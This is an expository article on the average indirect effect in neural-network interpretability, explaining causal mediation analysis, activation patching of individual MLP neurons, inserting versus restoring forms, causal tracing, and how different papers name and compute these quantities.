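# Average indirect effect: measuring which individual neurons drive a language model's behaviour

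## Neurons, behaviours and interventions in a language model

The average indirect effect of a neuron is the mean change in a language model's output when that neuron alone is given the activation it would have had on a different prompt. It is used in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, to rank neurons by how much they contribute to a particular behaviour, such as continuing a sentence with *she* rather than *he*, or choosing a plural verb after a plural subject. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for separating the paths through which a cause affects an outcome. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied these methods to language models in a study of gender bias, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) uses causal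 mediation analysis as the framework for a survey of mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

### From a prompt to scores for the next word

A language model takes a piece of text and scores every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Most language models are transformers. A transformer first looks up a vector, a list of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers, for each token in the prompt. Given *The nurse said that*, it looks up one vector for *The*, one for *nurse* and so on. A stack of layers then revises all of these vectors.

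Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. For a single token position, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step at layer $i$ as

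$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of the attention block, $m^{(i)}$ is the output of the MLP block, and $r^{(0)}$ is the vector that the model looked up for the token.

Attention moves information between positions. In the nurse example, the model predicts the pronoun at the position of *that*, a word that doesn't indicate gender, so some attention block must already have copied information there from the position of *nurse*. The MLP blocks process each position separately and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

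After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix, the unembedding. This yields a single number for each item in the vocabulary, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

### What one MLP neuron reads and writes

For GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the MLP block as

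$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream at one position after a rescaling step (layer normalisation), the $W$s and $b$s are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, GeLU, which the block applies to every entry separately. GeLU passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. An MLP neuron is one entry of the vector that comes out of $\sigma$, before $W_{\text{out}}$ (the down-projection) mixes the entries together. For neuron $j$, the activation is

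$$h_j = \sigma(w_{\text{in}}^{j}\cdot x + b_j),$$

and the neuron's contribution to the residual stream is $h_j\,w_{\text{out}}^{j}$.

A neuron reads from the residual stream by taking the dot product of $x$ with $w_{\text{in}}^{j}$, which is large when $x$ points in that direction. It writes to the stream by adding $h_j\,w_{\text{out}}^{j}$. Training has fixed $w_{\text{out}}^{j}$, so only $h_j$ varies from prompt to prompt. If an experimenter overwrites $h_j$ with another value $h'_j$, the residual stream at that position shifts by exactly $(h'_j - h_j)\,w_{\text{out}}^{j}$, and every later block computes its output from the shifted vector. In the last layer the shift goes almost directly into the logits through the unembedding, but a shift in an early layer first passes through many more nonlinear blocks. No short formula gives the effect of an early shift on the output, so the experimenter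 has to run the model or approximate the run.

A neuron also has a separate activation at each token position, and the same neuron may matter at *nurse* but not at *that*. Arora and colleagues therefore treat one neuron at two positions as two units.

Most recent models use a slightly more complicated neuron. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) names PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the families with a gated design, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two reading vectors in place of one. As Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set it out (leaving aside constants), the activation is

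$$h = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,\cdot\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x),$$

where Swish is a smooth curve much like GeLU. When the gate term is strongly positive, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative depending on the other factor, so the same neuron adds its output vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. Gerstner and Schütze also point out a symmetry. Reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour untouched. The sign of a gated activation is therefore a convention, and one can't read "positive" as "concept present". The effect of overwriting the activation doesn't depend on the convention, because the activation and the output vector flip together.

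### MLP neurons and hidden-state coordinates

Researchers use "neuron" in different ways. Vig and colleagues use it for a single entry of the vector that a layer passes to the next, while Mueller and colleagues use it for any coordinate of any activation vector, including the output of an MLP block. "Hidden-state coordinate" is a better name for an entry of the layer's vector, because such an entry differs from an MLP neuron in ways that affect what we can conclude from its score.

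One difference is that a hidden-state coordinate sums contributions from the token's original vector and from every attention block and MLP neuron in the layers so far. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written to the residual stream is a hundred times its number of dimensions.

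The deeper difference is that the residual stream's coordinates are mathematically arbitrary. Every block reads the residual stream through a matrix and writes to it through a matrix. If we apply any rotation to all the matrices that write, and its inverse to all the matrices that read, the two cancel, and the new model gives the same output as the old one on every prompt. Yet coordinate 17 of its residual stream now holds a blend of what the old coordinates held. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Toy Models of Superposition* that such a representation has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture distinguishes its axes from any other set of directions.

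The same trick fails on MLP neurons because of the nonlinearity. For example, ReLU, a simpler relative of GeLU that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, turns the inputs $(1, -1)$ of two neurons into $(1, 0)$. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back then gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. Reordering the neurons doesn't change what the model computes, but rotating them does. Individual neurons are therefore special in a way that individual coordinates of the residual stream are not, which creates some incentive during training to align concepts with them.

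In practice, some residual-stream coordinates do stand out in trained models. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter transformer with 1,280 coordinates and found that between 20 and 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer. They then retrained the model with a normalisation step that treats all directions alike, and rotated the result at random. The rotation changed the loss by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. The trained model therefore did not need those particular axes, but something in training had still favoured them. The tentative explanation is that Adam, the standard training algorithm, rescales the update to each weight individually.

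Even with a preferred basis, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, though the concepts then interfere with each other somewhat. Gurnee and colleagues made a measurement that bears on how much the neuron basis matters. They took five GPT-2-medium models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they searched each of the others for the neuron whose activations correlated with it best over 100 million tokens. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly rotating the other models' neurons. Of 98,304 neurons, 1,253 beat the baseline by more than 0.5. They acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary, but it picks out a real minority of neurons that reappear across training runs and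 that random directions do not reproduce.

A hidden-state coordinate's causal score is still a fact about the trained model. The claim that only a few coordinates carry the behaviour is less secure, because it might not hold for a rotated model with identical outputs.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

Measuring a neuron's contribution to a behaviour requires a number that represents the behaviour. The simplest choice is the probability of one word. In Vig and colleagues' worked example, the model assigns a probability of about 3.1% to *he* and about 22.4% to *she* as the next word after *The nurse said that*.

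The trouble with a single probability is that it moves for reasons that have nothing to do with gender. The two pronouns share about a quarter of the total, and the rest lies on other continuations. If some change to the model made any pronoun twice as likely here, *he* would rise to 6.2% and *she* to 44.8%, and anyone watching *he* alone would record a large effect on a preference that hadn't changed at all. Vig and colleagues therefore divide one by the other:

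$$y = \frac{p(\textit{he})}{p(\textit{she})} = \frac{3.1}{22.4} \approx 0.14.$$

A value of 1 would mean no preference between the two words, and values below 1 mean a preference for the stereotype. The doubling does not change this ratio.

Later work mostly uses the logit difference, $z_{\textit{he}} - z_{\textit{she}}$. It carries the same information. The softmax denominator is common to both words and cancels, so

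$$\log\frac{p(\textit{he})}{p(\textit{she})} = z_{\textit{he}} - z_{\textit{she}},$$

which comes to about $-2.0$ in the nurse example. On this scale a doubling of the ratio and a halving are steps of equal size in opposite directions, whereas the raw ratio squeezes every preference for *she* into the interval between 0 and 1 and lets preferences for *he* run to infinity. Arora and colleagues use the logit difference for grammar: after *The parents*, they subtract the logit of *is* from the logit of *are*.

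Any such output metric is narrow by design. It compares two words out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands and misses anything that doesn't affect that comparison. Vig and colleagues acknowledged, for example, that comparing *he* with *she* leaves out singular *they*, and ran separate experiments to cover it.

### Why correlation with a concept is not enough

An older way to study neurons is to find what their activations correlate with. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as the gender or number of the subject, from the model's internal activations. Probes became popular in the late 2010s, when pretrained transformers had begun to outperform other models and researchers could not explain why. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property.

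The model does not necessarily use that information, and the formula for an MLP neuron shows why. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when the subject of the sentence is female, but its output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ points in a direction that no later block reads and that the unembedding ignores. A probe on this neuron would always be right, even though changing the neuron's activation would not change any logit. Real neurons are rarely this clear-cut, but Vig and colleagues make the general point that a representation may contain information by coincidence, and that it is hard to tell what the model had learned from what the probe learned during its own training. Mueller and colleagues add that a probe may detect some other property that tends to accompany the one of interest.

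The experimenter can instead intervene by running the model on a prompt, overwriting one activation partway through, letting the remaining layers compute as usual, and comparing the output metric with its value in an untouched run. When the replacement activation comes from a run on another prompt, the procedure is called activation patching. In the nurse example, the other prompt could be *The man said that*. The experimenter would give a neuron the activation it has for *man* and check whether the balance between *he* and *she* changes. Unlike a probe, this shows whether the activation's value affects the metric, though only for this metric and this prompt. It doesn't show which concept the neuron responds to.

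Researchers were overwriting activations before 2020. Mueller and colleagues describe work from 2018 that used a probe's gradients to alter a network's internal state, and work from 2019 that controlled tense, gender and number in machine translation through single neurons. Vig and colleagues contributed a systematic procedure that scores every component. If an experimenter replaces a layer's entire output, at every position, with its value from the other prompt, the model produces the other prompt's output, because all information has to pass through the layer's output. The result doesn't show where in the layer the behaviour sits. Patching a single neuron leaves everything else in place, so any change in the model's output is due to that neuron.

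### Mediation, and why a model is easier to study than a patient

The framework that Vig and colleagues borrowed comes from research on people. The statisticians James Robins and Sander Greenland worked on it in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a version in 2001 with a well-known example. A drug acts on a disease but also gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin affects the disease too. A trial that compares patients on the drug with patients off it measures the combined effect of both routes. A doctor might want to know the two effects separately, because a patient who could be kept off aspirin would get only the drug's direct effect.

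Aspirin is a mediator in this story because the treatment influences it and it influences the outcome. A neuron fits the same description, with the prompt as the treatment and the output metric as the outcome. Changing *nurse* to *man* in the prompt changes the neuron's activation, which may change the balance between *he* and *she* in the output. The indirect effect is the part of the change in the outcome that passes through the mediator.

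This part is very hard to measure in a trial. Patients who take aspirin may differ from those who don't, for instance in age or general health, and those differences may themselves affect the disease. Randomising the drug doesn't solve this, because the aspirin isn't randomised. A more basic obstacle is that when a patient receives drug A, no one can observe what drug B would have done to the same patient at the same time. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The indirect effect depends on an even stranger outcome, which no actual patient ever experiences, where the patient does not take the drug but takes exactly as much aspirin as he would have taken with it.

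An experimenter can intervene on a neuron in a language model by running the counterfactual prompt, recording the neuron's activation, and then substituting that activation while running the original prompt. The same model can be tested under any combination of interventions, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. Gurnee and colleagues note that neural networks are fully observable and mostly deterministic, and that one can run them on any input with arbitrary changes to their internals, using few resources. Intervening also removes confounding, because the experimenter sets the activation directly and no hidden trait of the prompt determines it.

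This removes the problem of unobserved outcomes, but a patched run is still artificial. The model processes a sentence about a nurse while one of its neurons holds the value from a sentence about a man, a combination that might never occur on real text. The effect can also vary between sentences, so researchers average it over many prompts. This average summarises effects that can be measured on each prompt, whereas a drug trial averages over patients because researchers observe only one outcome for each.

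## Defining the indirect effect of one neuron

Take one neuron $n$, an original prompt $x$ (*The nurse said that*), a counterfactual prompt $x'$ (*The man said that*) and an output metric $m$, here the logit of *he* minus the logit of *she*. Let $n(x)$ be the neuron's activation on $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the metric on an ordinary run. Let $m(x;\,n\leftarrow n(x'))$ be the metric when the model runs on $x$ while the experimenter holds the neuron at the value it had on $x'$. Two prompts and two values for the neuron make four possible runs:

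| | Neuron at its value on $x$ | Neuron at its value on $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs on $x$ | $m(x)$ | $m(x;\,n\leftarrow n(x'))$ |
| Model runs on $x'$ | $m(x';\,n\leftarrow n(x))$ | $m(x')$ |

Two cells of this table, $m(x)$ and $m(x')$, come from runs without intervention, and the other two come from patched runs. The total, direct and indirect effects are each the difference between two cells.

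### Total, indirect and direct effects

The total effect is the change in the metric when the whole prompt changes:

$$\mathrm{TE} = m(x') - m(x).$$

In Vig and colleagues' example, replacing *nurse* with *man* changes the probability of *he* to 31.5% and of *she* to 2.4%. The logit difference rises from about $-2.0$ to about $+2.6$, so the total effect is about 4.6.

The indirect effect is the change in the metric when the prompt stays the same and only the neuron takes its counterfactual value:

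$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{insert}}(n) = m(x;\,n\leftarrow n(x')) - m(x).$$

This is the inserting form. If giving one neuron its *man* value moves the logit difference from $-2.0$ to $-1.9$, its indirect effect is $+0.1$, about 2% of the total effect. A value of $-0.1$ would mean that this neuron's response to the edit pushes the model towards *she*, against the overall change.

For the direct effect, the experimenter changes the prompt but keeps the neuron at its original value:

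$$\mathrm{DE}(n) = m(x';\,n\leftarrow n(x)) - m(x).$$

The direct effect covers every route from the prompt to the output that avoids $n$, including routes through the attention blocks and all the other neurons, so the word "direct" is slightly misleading. One neuron is such a small part of a model that the direct effect will usually be close to the total effect, and researchers rarely report it.

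The restoring form of the indirect effect uses the same patched run as the direct effect, but compares it with the counterfactual prompt:

$$\mathrm{IE}_{\text{restore}}(n) = m(x';\,n\leftarrow n(x)) - m(x').$$

In the restoring form, the experimenter starts from the sentence about a man and puts back one activation from the sentence about a nurse. Restoring moves the neuron in the opposite direction from inserting, so a neuron that carries part of the behaviour normally gets opposite signs in the two forms. Giving such a neuron its *man* value in the nurse sentence raises the logit difference, and giving it its *nurse* value in the man sentence lowers the difference. Some authors reverse one of the subtractions so that important components score positive, so checking the order helps when comparing numbers across papers.

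If the metric is simply the neuron's contribution plus everything else's, the two forms are equal in size and it doesn't matter which one an experimenter uses. In general they differ. One identity always holds, because the patched term cancels:

$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{DE}(n) - \mathrm{IE}_{\text{restore}}(n).$$

No such identity connects the total effect with $\mathrm{DE}(n)$ and the inserting form.

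### From one pair to an average

The average indirect effect is the mean over $N$ prompt pairs. In the inserting form,

$$\mathrm{AIE}(n) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[m(x_i;\,n\leftarrow n(x'_i)) - m(x_i)\Big].$$

Positive and negative effects cancel in the average, so changing the word has to move the metric in the same direction for every pair. Suppose half the pairs change *nurse* to *man* and the other half change *doctor* to *woman*. If the metric is always *he* minus *she*, a neuron that carries gender might score $+0.1$ on the first half and $-0.1$ on the second, for an average of zero. Vig and colleagues avoid this by making the metric depend on the profession. The numerator of their ratio always uses the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, which is *he* for a nurse and *she* for a doctor.

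Even with a consistent metric, an average near zero can mean either that the neuron has no effect on any prompt or that it has strong positive and negative effects that cancel out. Telling these cases apart requires checking the effects on individual prompts.

Researchers also have to choose which token positions to patch. Vig and colleagues patch only at the profession word. The score from patching every position at once does not necessarily equal the sum of the scores from patching each position separately.

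### When inserting and restoring disagree

Consider three neurons $a$, $b$ and $c$, each with activation 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, and suppose that the rest of the model combines them into

$$m = 2\min(1,\,a+b) + c.$$

The metric is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt, so the total effect is $-3$. The part worth 2 is present whenever at least one of $a$ and $b$ is active (a logical OR).

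To insert the counterfactual value of $a$, the experimenter sets $a$ to 0 and leaves $b$ and $c$ at 1. The sum $a+b$ drops from 2 to 1, but the minimum is still 1, so the metric stays at 3 and the inserting effect of $a$ is 0. To restore $a$, the experimenter sets it to 1 on the counterfactual prompt, where $b$ and $c$ are 0. The sum $a+b$ rises from 0 to 1 and the metric rises from 0 to 2, so the restoring effect is $+2$.

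Suppose instead that the model needs both neurons, like a logical AND:

$$m = 2ab + c.$$

The metric is again 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. Setting $a$ to 0 in the original run makes the product 0 and leaves only $c$, so the metric falls to 1 and the inserting effect is $-2$. Setting $a$ to 1 in the counterfactual run leaves the metric at 0 because $b$ is still 0, so the restoring effect is 0.

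| Metric | Neuron | Inserting effect | Restoring effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\min(1,\,a+b)+c$ | $a$ (or $b$) | $0$ | $+2$ |
| $2\min(1,\,a+b)+c$ | $c$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |
| $2ab+c$ | $a$ (or $b$) | $-2$ | $0$ |
| $2ab+c$ | $c$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |

Inserting tests whether the neuron's original activation is necessary for the metric while everything else is intact. In the OR model, $a$ isn't necessary, because $b$ alone keeps the term at 2. In the AND model, $a$ is necessary for two of the three points. Restoring tests whether the neuron's original activation is sufficient to bring the metric back while everything else is in its counterfactual state. In the OR model, $a$ is sufficient for two of the three points, but in the AND model it isn't sufficient for any.

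The result $-2$ shows that the metric depends on $a$ being 1 rather than 0, but the experimenter hasn't tried any other value. The conclusion also depends on the prompts. In the OR model, $a$ would become necessary on an original prompt where $b$ was inactive.

The choice matters most when researchers use the scores to rank neurons. In the OR model, inserting alone ranks $c$ first and gives $a$ and $b$ scores of zero, although $a$ and $b$ together supply two thirds of the metric. In the AND model, restoring alone leads to the same mistake. The scores also don't sum to the total effect, because $a$ and $b$ interact. The inserting effects of all three neurons sum to $-1$ in the OR model and $-5$ in the AND model, while the total effect is $-3$ in both.

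A transformer can easily compute functions like these. When $a$ and $b are each 0 or 1, a single later neuron can compute $ab$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. Subtracting that neuron's output from a stream that already contains $a+b$ gives $\min(1,\,a+b)$.

In real models, the two forms disagree more on some tasks than on others. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, computed both for every attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention block) in several models, and compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. They report a correlation of 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, the correlation was 0.513, and it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL,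 the largest GPT-2. They attribute the difference to how far apart the prompts are, since similar prompts leave less room for interaction. A single neuron usually makes a much smaller change than an attention head, but small contributions would not by themselves make the two forms agree for a pair of neurons wired like $a$ and $b$.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues credit Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) with the AND and OR explanation, and argue that real heads also interact in other ways. They also note that inserting is the current default for measuring importance in transformers. A neuron that scores low in a study that uses inserting may therefore do nothing, or it may have a substitute.

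### Where the definitions come from

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that statistically adjusting for the mediator, the usual way to separate direct from indirect effects, can give biased estimates. Even a crossover trial, where the same patients receive both treatments in turn, can't separate the two effects without special assumptions.

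Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguished natural effects from controlled ones. For a controlled direct effect, we fix the mediator at a level we choose, such as one aspirin for every patient, and compare patients on the drug with patients off it. For a natural direct effect, we let each patient take as much aspirin as he would have taken without the drug. In a language model, we could measure a controlled direct effect by clamping a neuron to zero on both prompts and seeing how much the prompt still changes the output. Activation patching follows the natural version, because it replaces the neuron's value with the one it takes on the other prompt.

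Pearl pointed out that indirect effects have no controlled version, because the direct route contains no variable that we could hold constant to switch it off. His solution was to withhold the drug and change only the aspirin, setting it to the level it would have under treatment. If $x$ is the untreated condition and $x'$ is the treated one, this is the inserting form.

One of Pearl's cases has the same structure as the AND model. A patient takes aspirin if and only if he is on a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would take the drug without aspirin. If aspirin does nothing on its own, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures him. Starting from the treated patient gives a different answer, because taking away his aspirin removes the whole benefit.

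Vig and colleagues took over Pearl's natural effects but expressed them as proportions. Each effect is the new value of their ratio $y = p(\textit{he})/p(\textit{she})$ divided by the old one, minus one. The natural indirect effect of a neuron is therefore the average of

$$\frac{y(x;\,n\leftarrow n(x'))}{y(x)} - 1,$$

and the total effect of changing *nurse* to *man* is $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. They divide by the original ratio because it varies so much from sentence to sentence. Since $y$ is the exponential of the logit difference, there is a simple conversion for any one prompt:

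$$\text{proportional effect} = e^{\mathrm{IE}} - 1,$$

where $\mathrm{IE}$ is the effect on the logit difference. An effect of 0.1 on the logit difference becomes 0.105, which is nearly the same. Large effects, however, lose the symmetry of the logit scale: changing *man* to *nurse* gives $0.14/13.1 - 1 \approx -0.99$, against 92.6 for the reverse edit.

### Causal tracing and the label AIE

The label AIE comes from causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). One of their prompts is *The Space Needle is in downtown*, which the model should continue with *Seattle*. They run the model three times.

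The clean run processes the prompt normally and stores every hidden state (the full residual-stream vector at each layer and token position). The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, *Space Needle*. The noise is about three times as large as the normal spread of those embeddings, so the model loses much of the information about which building the sentence is about. The last run repeats the corrupted run but restores one hidden state from the clean run, at one layer and one position, and the model continues from there.

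The total effect is the probability of *Seattle* in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of a hidden state is the probability of *Seattle* when that state is restored in the corrupted run, minus its probability without the restoration. Averaging over 1,000 factual statements gives the average total effect (ATE) and the average indirect effect (AIE). In GPT-2 XL the ATE was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 hidden state at the last token of the subject gave an AIE of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total. Restoring only an MLP block's output at this position gave a peak AIE of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention block. The researchers also tried computing the direct effect but found it noisy and uninformative.

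Causal tracing thus restores original activations, whereas Vig and colleagues insert counterfactual ones. Causal tracing also uses noise in place of a counterfactual sentence. Both of Meng and colleagues' effects are positive when a hidden state supports the correct answer, because they use the corrupted run as the baseline.

Meng and colleagues also use a different unit. They write of "neuron activations" in their abstract, but they restore an entire hidden state vector or the entire output of a block, either of which combines the contributions of thousands of neurons. An AIE of 8.7 points for a hidden state doesn't imply that any single neuron has an effect of comparable size.

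*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the same label, AIE, for a restoring effect in which the replacement value is an averaged activation instead of one from a matching prompt. The paper studies prompts that teach a task by example, such as a list of words with their antonyms followed by a new word. Todd, Li and colleagues shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. While running the model on a shuffled prompt, they replaced the output of one attention head with its mean over intact prompts for the same task, and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Their AIE averages this rise over the prompts within each task and then over tasks.

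### "Pure" and "total" indirect effects

Robins and Greenland introduced another pair of names, the *pure* indirect effect and the *total* indirect effect. Which name applies depends on which condition counts as the treatment and which as the baseline.

The pure indirect effect, which Pearl calls the natural indirect effect, is the change in the outcome when only the mediator moves to its treatment value and everything else stays at baseline. (*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) likewise uses "pure" and "natural" direct effect as two names for one quantity.) The total indirect effect is how much the outcome falls when only the mediator returns to its baseline value and everything else stays at treatment.

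In a drug trial it is clear which condition is the treatment. With two prompts it isn't. We can think of the edit from *nurse* to *man* as the treatment, or of the original prompt as the treatment and the corrupted one as the baseline. If the two prompts swap roles, the names swap with them:

| Treatment | Baseline | Pure indirect effect | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x'$ | $x$ | inserting | restoring, sign reversed |
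| $x$ | $x'$ | restoring | inserting, sign reversed |

In the OR model, if the counterfactual prompt is the treatment, $a$ has a pure indirect effect of 0 and a total indirect effect of $-2$. If the original prompt is the treatment, these effects are 2 and 0, respectively. The model and the patched runs are the same in both cases.

This confusion arises in practice. Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, studied whether models distinguish sentences like *Mia and Lin laughed*, which implies *Mia laughed*, from sentences like *Mia and Lin pushed a rock*, which leaves open whether Mia pushed one by herself. Their original sentence is of the first kind, and their counterfactual sentence is of the second. They run the model on the counterfactual sentence and set a hidden-state coordinate, at all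 token positions at once, to its value on the original sentence. This is a restoring run, but they call the result the natural indirect effect, the name Vig and colleagues gave to the result of an inserting run. They explain that their quantity is Robins and Greenland's total indirect effect, whereas Vig and colleagues measure the pure one.

Ban and colleagues chose their version so that direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total effect. They measure effects as logarithms of odds ratios and cite a proof that the sum holds on this scale even when the mediator interacts with the rest of the model. Plain differences in a metric also add up exactly, as in the identity $\mathrm{TE} = \mathrm{DE}(n) - \mathrm{IE}_{\text{restore}}(n)$, because the patched run appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Vig and colleagues combine the same direct effect with the inserting form. With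 ordinary differences, that sum equals the total effect only when inserting and restoring have equal and opposite effects. They checked this condition for attention heads, on sentences in which the edit changes *she* to *he*, and found that it held approximately. A line fitted to the two quantities had a slope of 1.04, with $R^2 = 0.78$.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues treat the original prompt as the treatment and use "natural indirect effect" for what Robins and Greenland call the total indirect effect. Vig and colleagues treat the changed prompt as the treatment and use the term for what Robins and Greenland call the pure indirect effect. As a result, both groups use "natural" for the effect of inserting a neuron's value, but they subtract in opposite directions.

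| Study | Form | Subtraction | Name in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | inserting | patched minus original, as a proportion of the original | natural indirect effect |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | inserting | original minus patched | natural indirect effect |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | restoring | patched minus counterfactual | pure indirect effect |
| Ban and colleagues | restoring | counterfactual minus patched, in log odds | natural indirect effect |
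| Meng and colleagues | restoring | patched minus corrupted | indirect effect |
| Todd and colleagues | restoring | patched minus shuffled | causal indirect effect |

You therefore can't reliably tell from the name alone what someone measured. It is safer to check which prompt the model was given in the patched run and where the replacement activation came from.

### Indirect effects through later components

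Some papers use "indirect effect" differently. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) treats the change in a component's activation, rather than the change of prompt, as the cause, so the mediators are the components that come after that component.

Their *total effect* is the change in the output when they overwrite a component and let the change spread through the rest of the model. When the replacement comes from the counterfactual prompt, this is calculated from the same run and with the same subtraction as the inserting form of the indirect effect. Their *direct effect* is the part that the component writes straight into the logits while every other component keeps its original value. Their *indirect effect* is the part that reaches the output through later components.

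McGrath and colleagues apply these definitions to whole attention and MLP layers, but the direct effect is easy to write down for one MLP neuron at the last token position. If $u_{\textit{he}}$ and $u_{\textit{she}}$ are the unembedding vectors for the two pronouns, with the learned weights of the final normalisation step folded in, and $\sigma$ is the factor by which that step divides the stream, the direct effect of replacing $h_j$ with $h'_j$ on the logit difference is

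$$\frac{(h'_j - h_j)\;w_{\text{out}}^{j}\cdot(u_{\textit{he}} - u_{\textit{she}})}{\sigma},$$

provided that $\sigma$ stays at its value from the unpatched run. At an earlier position, such as *nurse*, a neuron has no direct effect of this kind on the next word, because some attention head has to move its contribution to the last position first.

The same effect can be called indirect in one vocabulary and direct in the other. Suppose a neuron in the last layer, at the last token position, raises the logit difference by 0.5 when set to its counterfactual activation. As Vig and colleagues use the term, its indirect effect is 0.5, because that much of the prompt's influence passes through the neuron. As McGrath and colleagues use it, the indirect effect is zero and the whole 0.5 is direct, because there is no later component for the neuron to act through.

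## Running the experiment: prompts, replacement values, metrics and sampling error

To compute an average indirect effect, an experimenter must choose the prompts, token positions, replacement value and metric. Each choice can change which neurons rank highest. Sampling error can also change the ranking, because each score is an average over a limited number of prompts and the ranking selects the largest of tens of thousands of scores.

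### The procedure step by step

These steps compute the inserting form for every MLP neuron in a model.

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in the respect under study, and choose the output metric. Set some of the pairs aside for step 7.
2. Run the model on both prompts of each pair without intervening. Record the metric for both, and store every neuron's activation on the counterfactual prompt at the chosen token position. If the total effect is close to zero, the model barely distinguishes the two prompts, and it is better to fix the prompts before going on.
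3. Run the model on the original prompt again. When the computation reaches the neuron under test, overwrite its activation with the stored value, and let the rest of the model compute as usual.
4. Record the metric and subtract its value from the unpatched run on the original prompt.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every pair, and compute the mean and the standard deviation of the differences.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every neuron, and rank the neurons by the size of the mean.
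7. Measure the highest-ranked neurons again on the pairs set aside in step 1.

A quick way to test the code is to record a neuron's activation on the original prompt and patch it into another run on the same prompt. The metric shouldn't change, apart from rounding error.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. With 100 pairs, step 2 takes 200 runs, but steps 3 to 6 take almost 3.7 million runs for a single token position, so researchers often estimate the scores from gradients instead.

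### The counterfactual prompt

A neuron's indirect effect can be nonzero only if its activation differs between the two prompts. Otherwise, step 3 replaces the activation with the same value, which changes nothing. Suppose a neuron is equally active at every word for a person, and later blocks pass on gender information only when this neuron is active. Its indirect effect is zero because its activation is the same at *nurse* and at *man*, but switching it off would remove the model's preference between *he* and *she*.

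Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences such as *Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to*, where the right answer is the name that occurs only once. Several of the model's attention heads help to detect that a name has occurred before. When the counterfactual prompt used three different names, so that no name repeated, inserting ranked one of these heads second out of 144. When the counterfactual prompt instead swapped the names, so that one of them still occurred twice, inserting ranked this head and three others of the same type outside the top 26. The model and the original prompts were the same in both cases.

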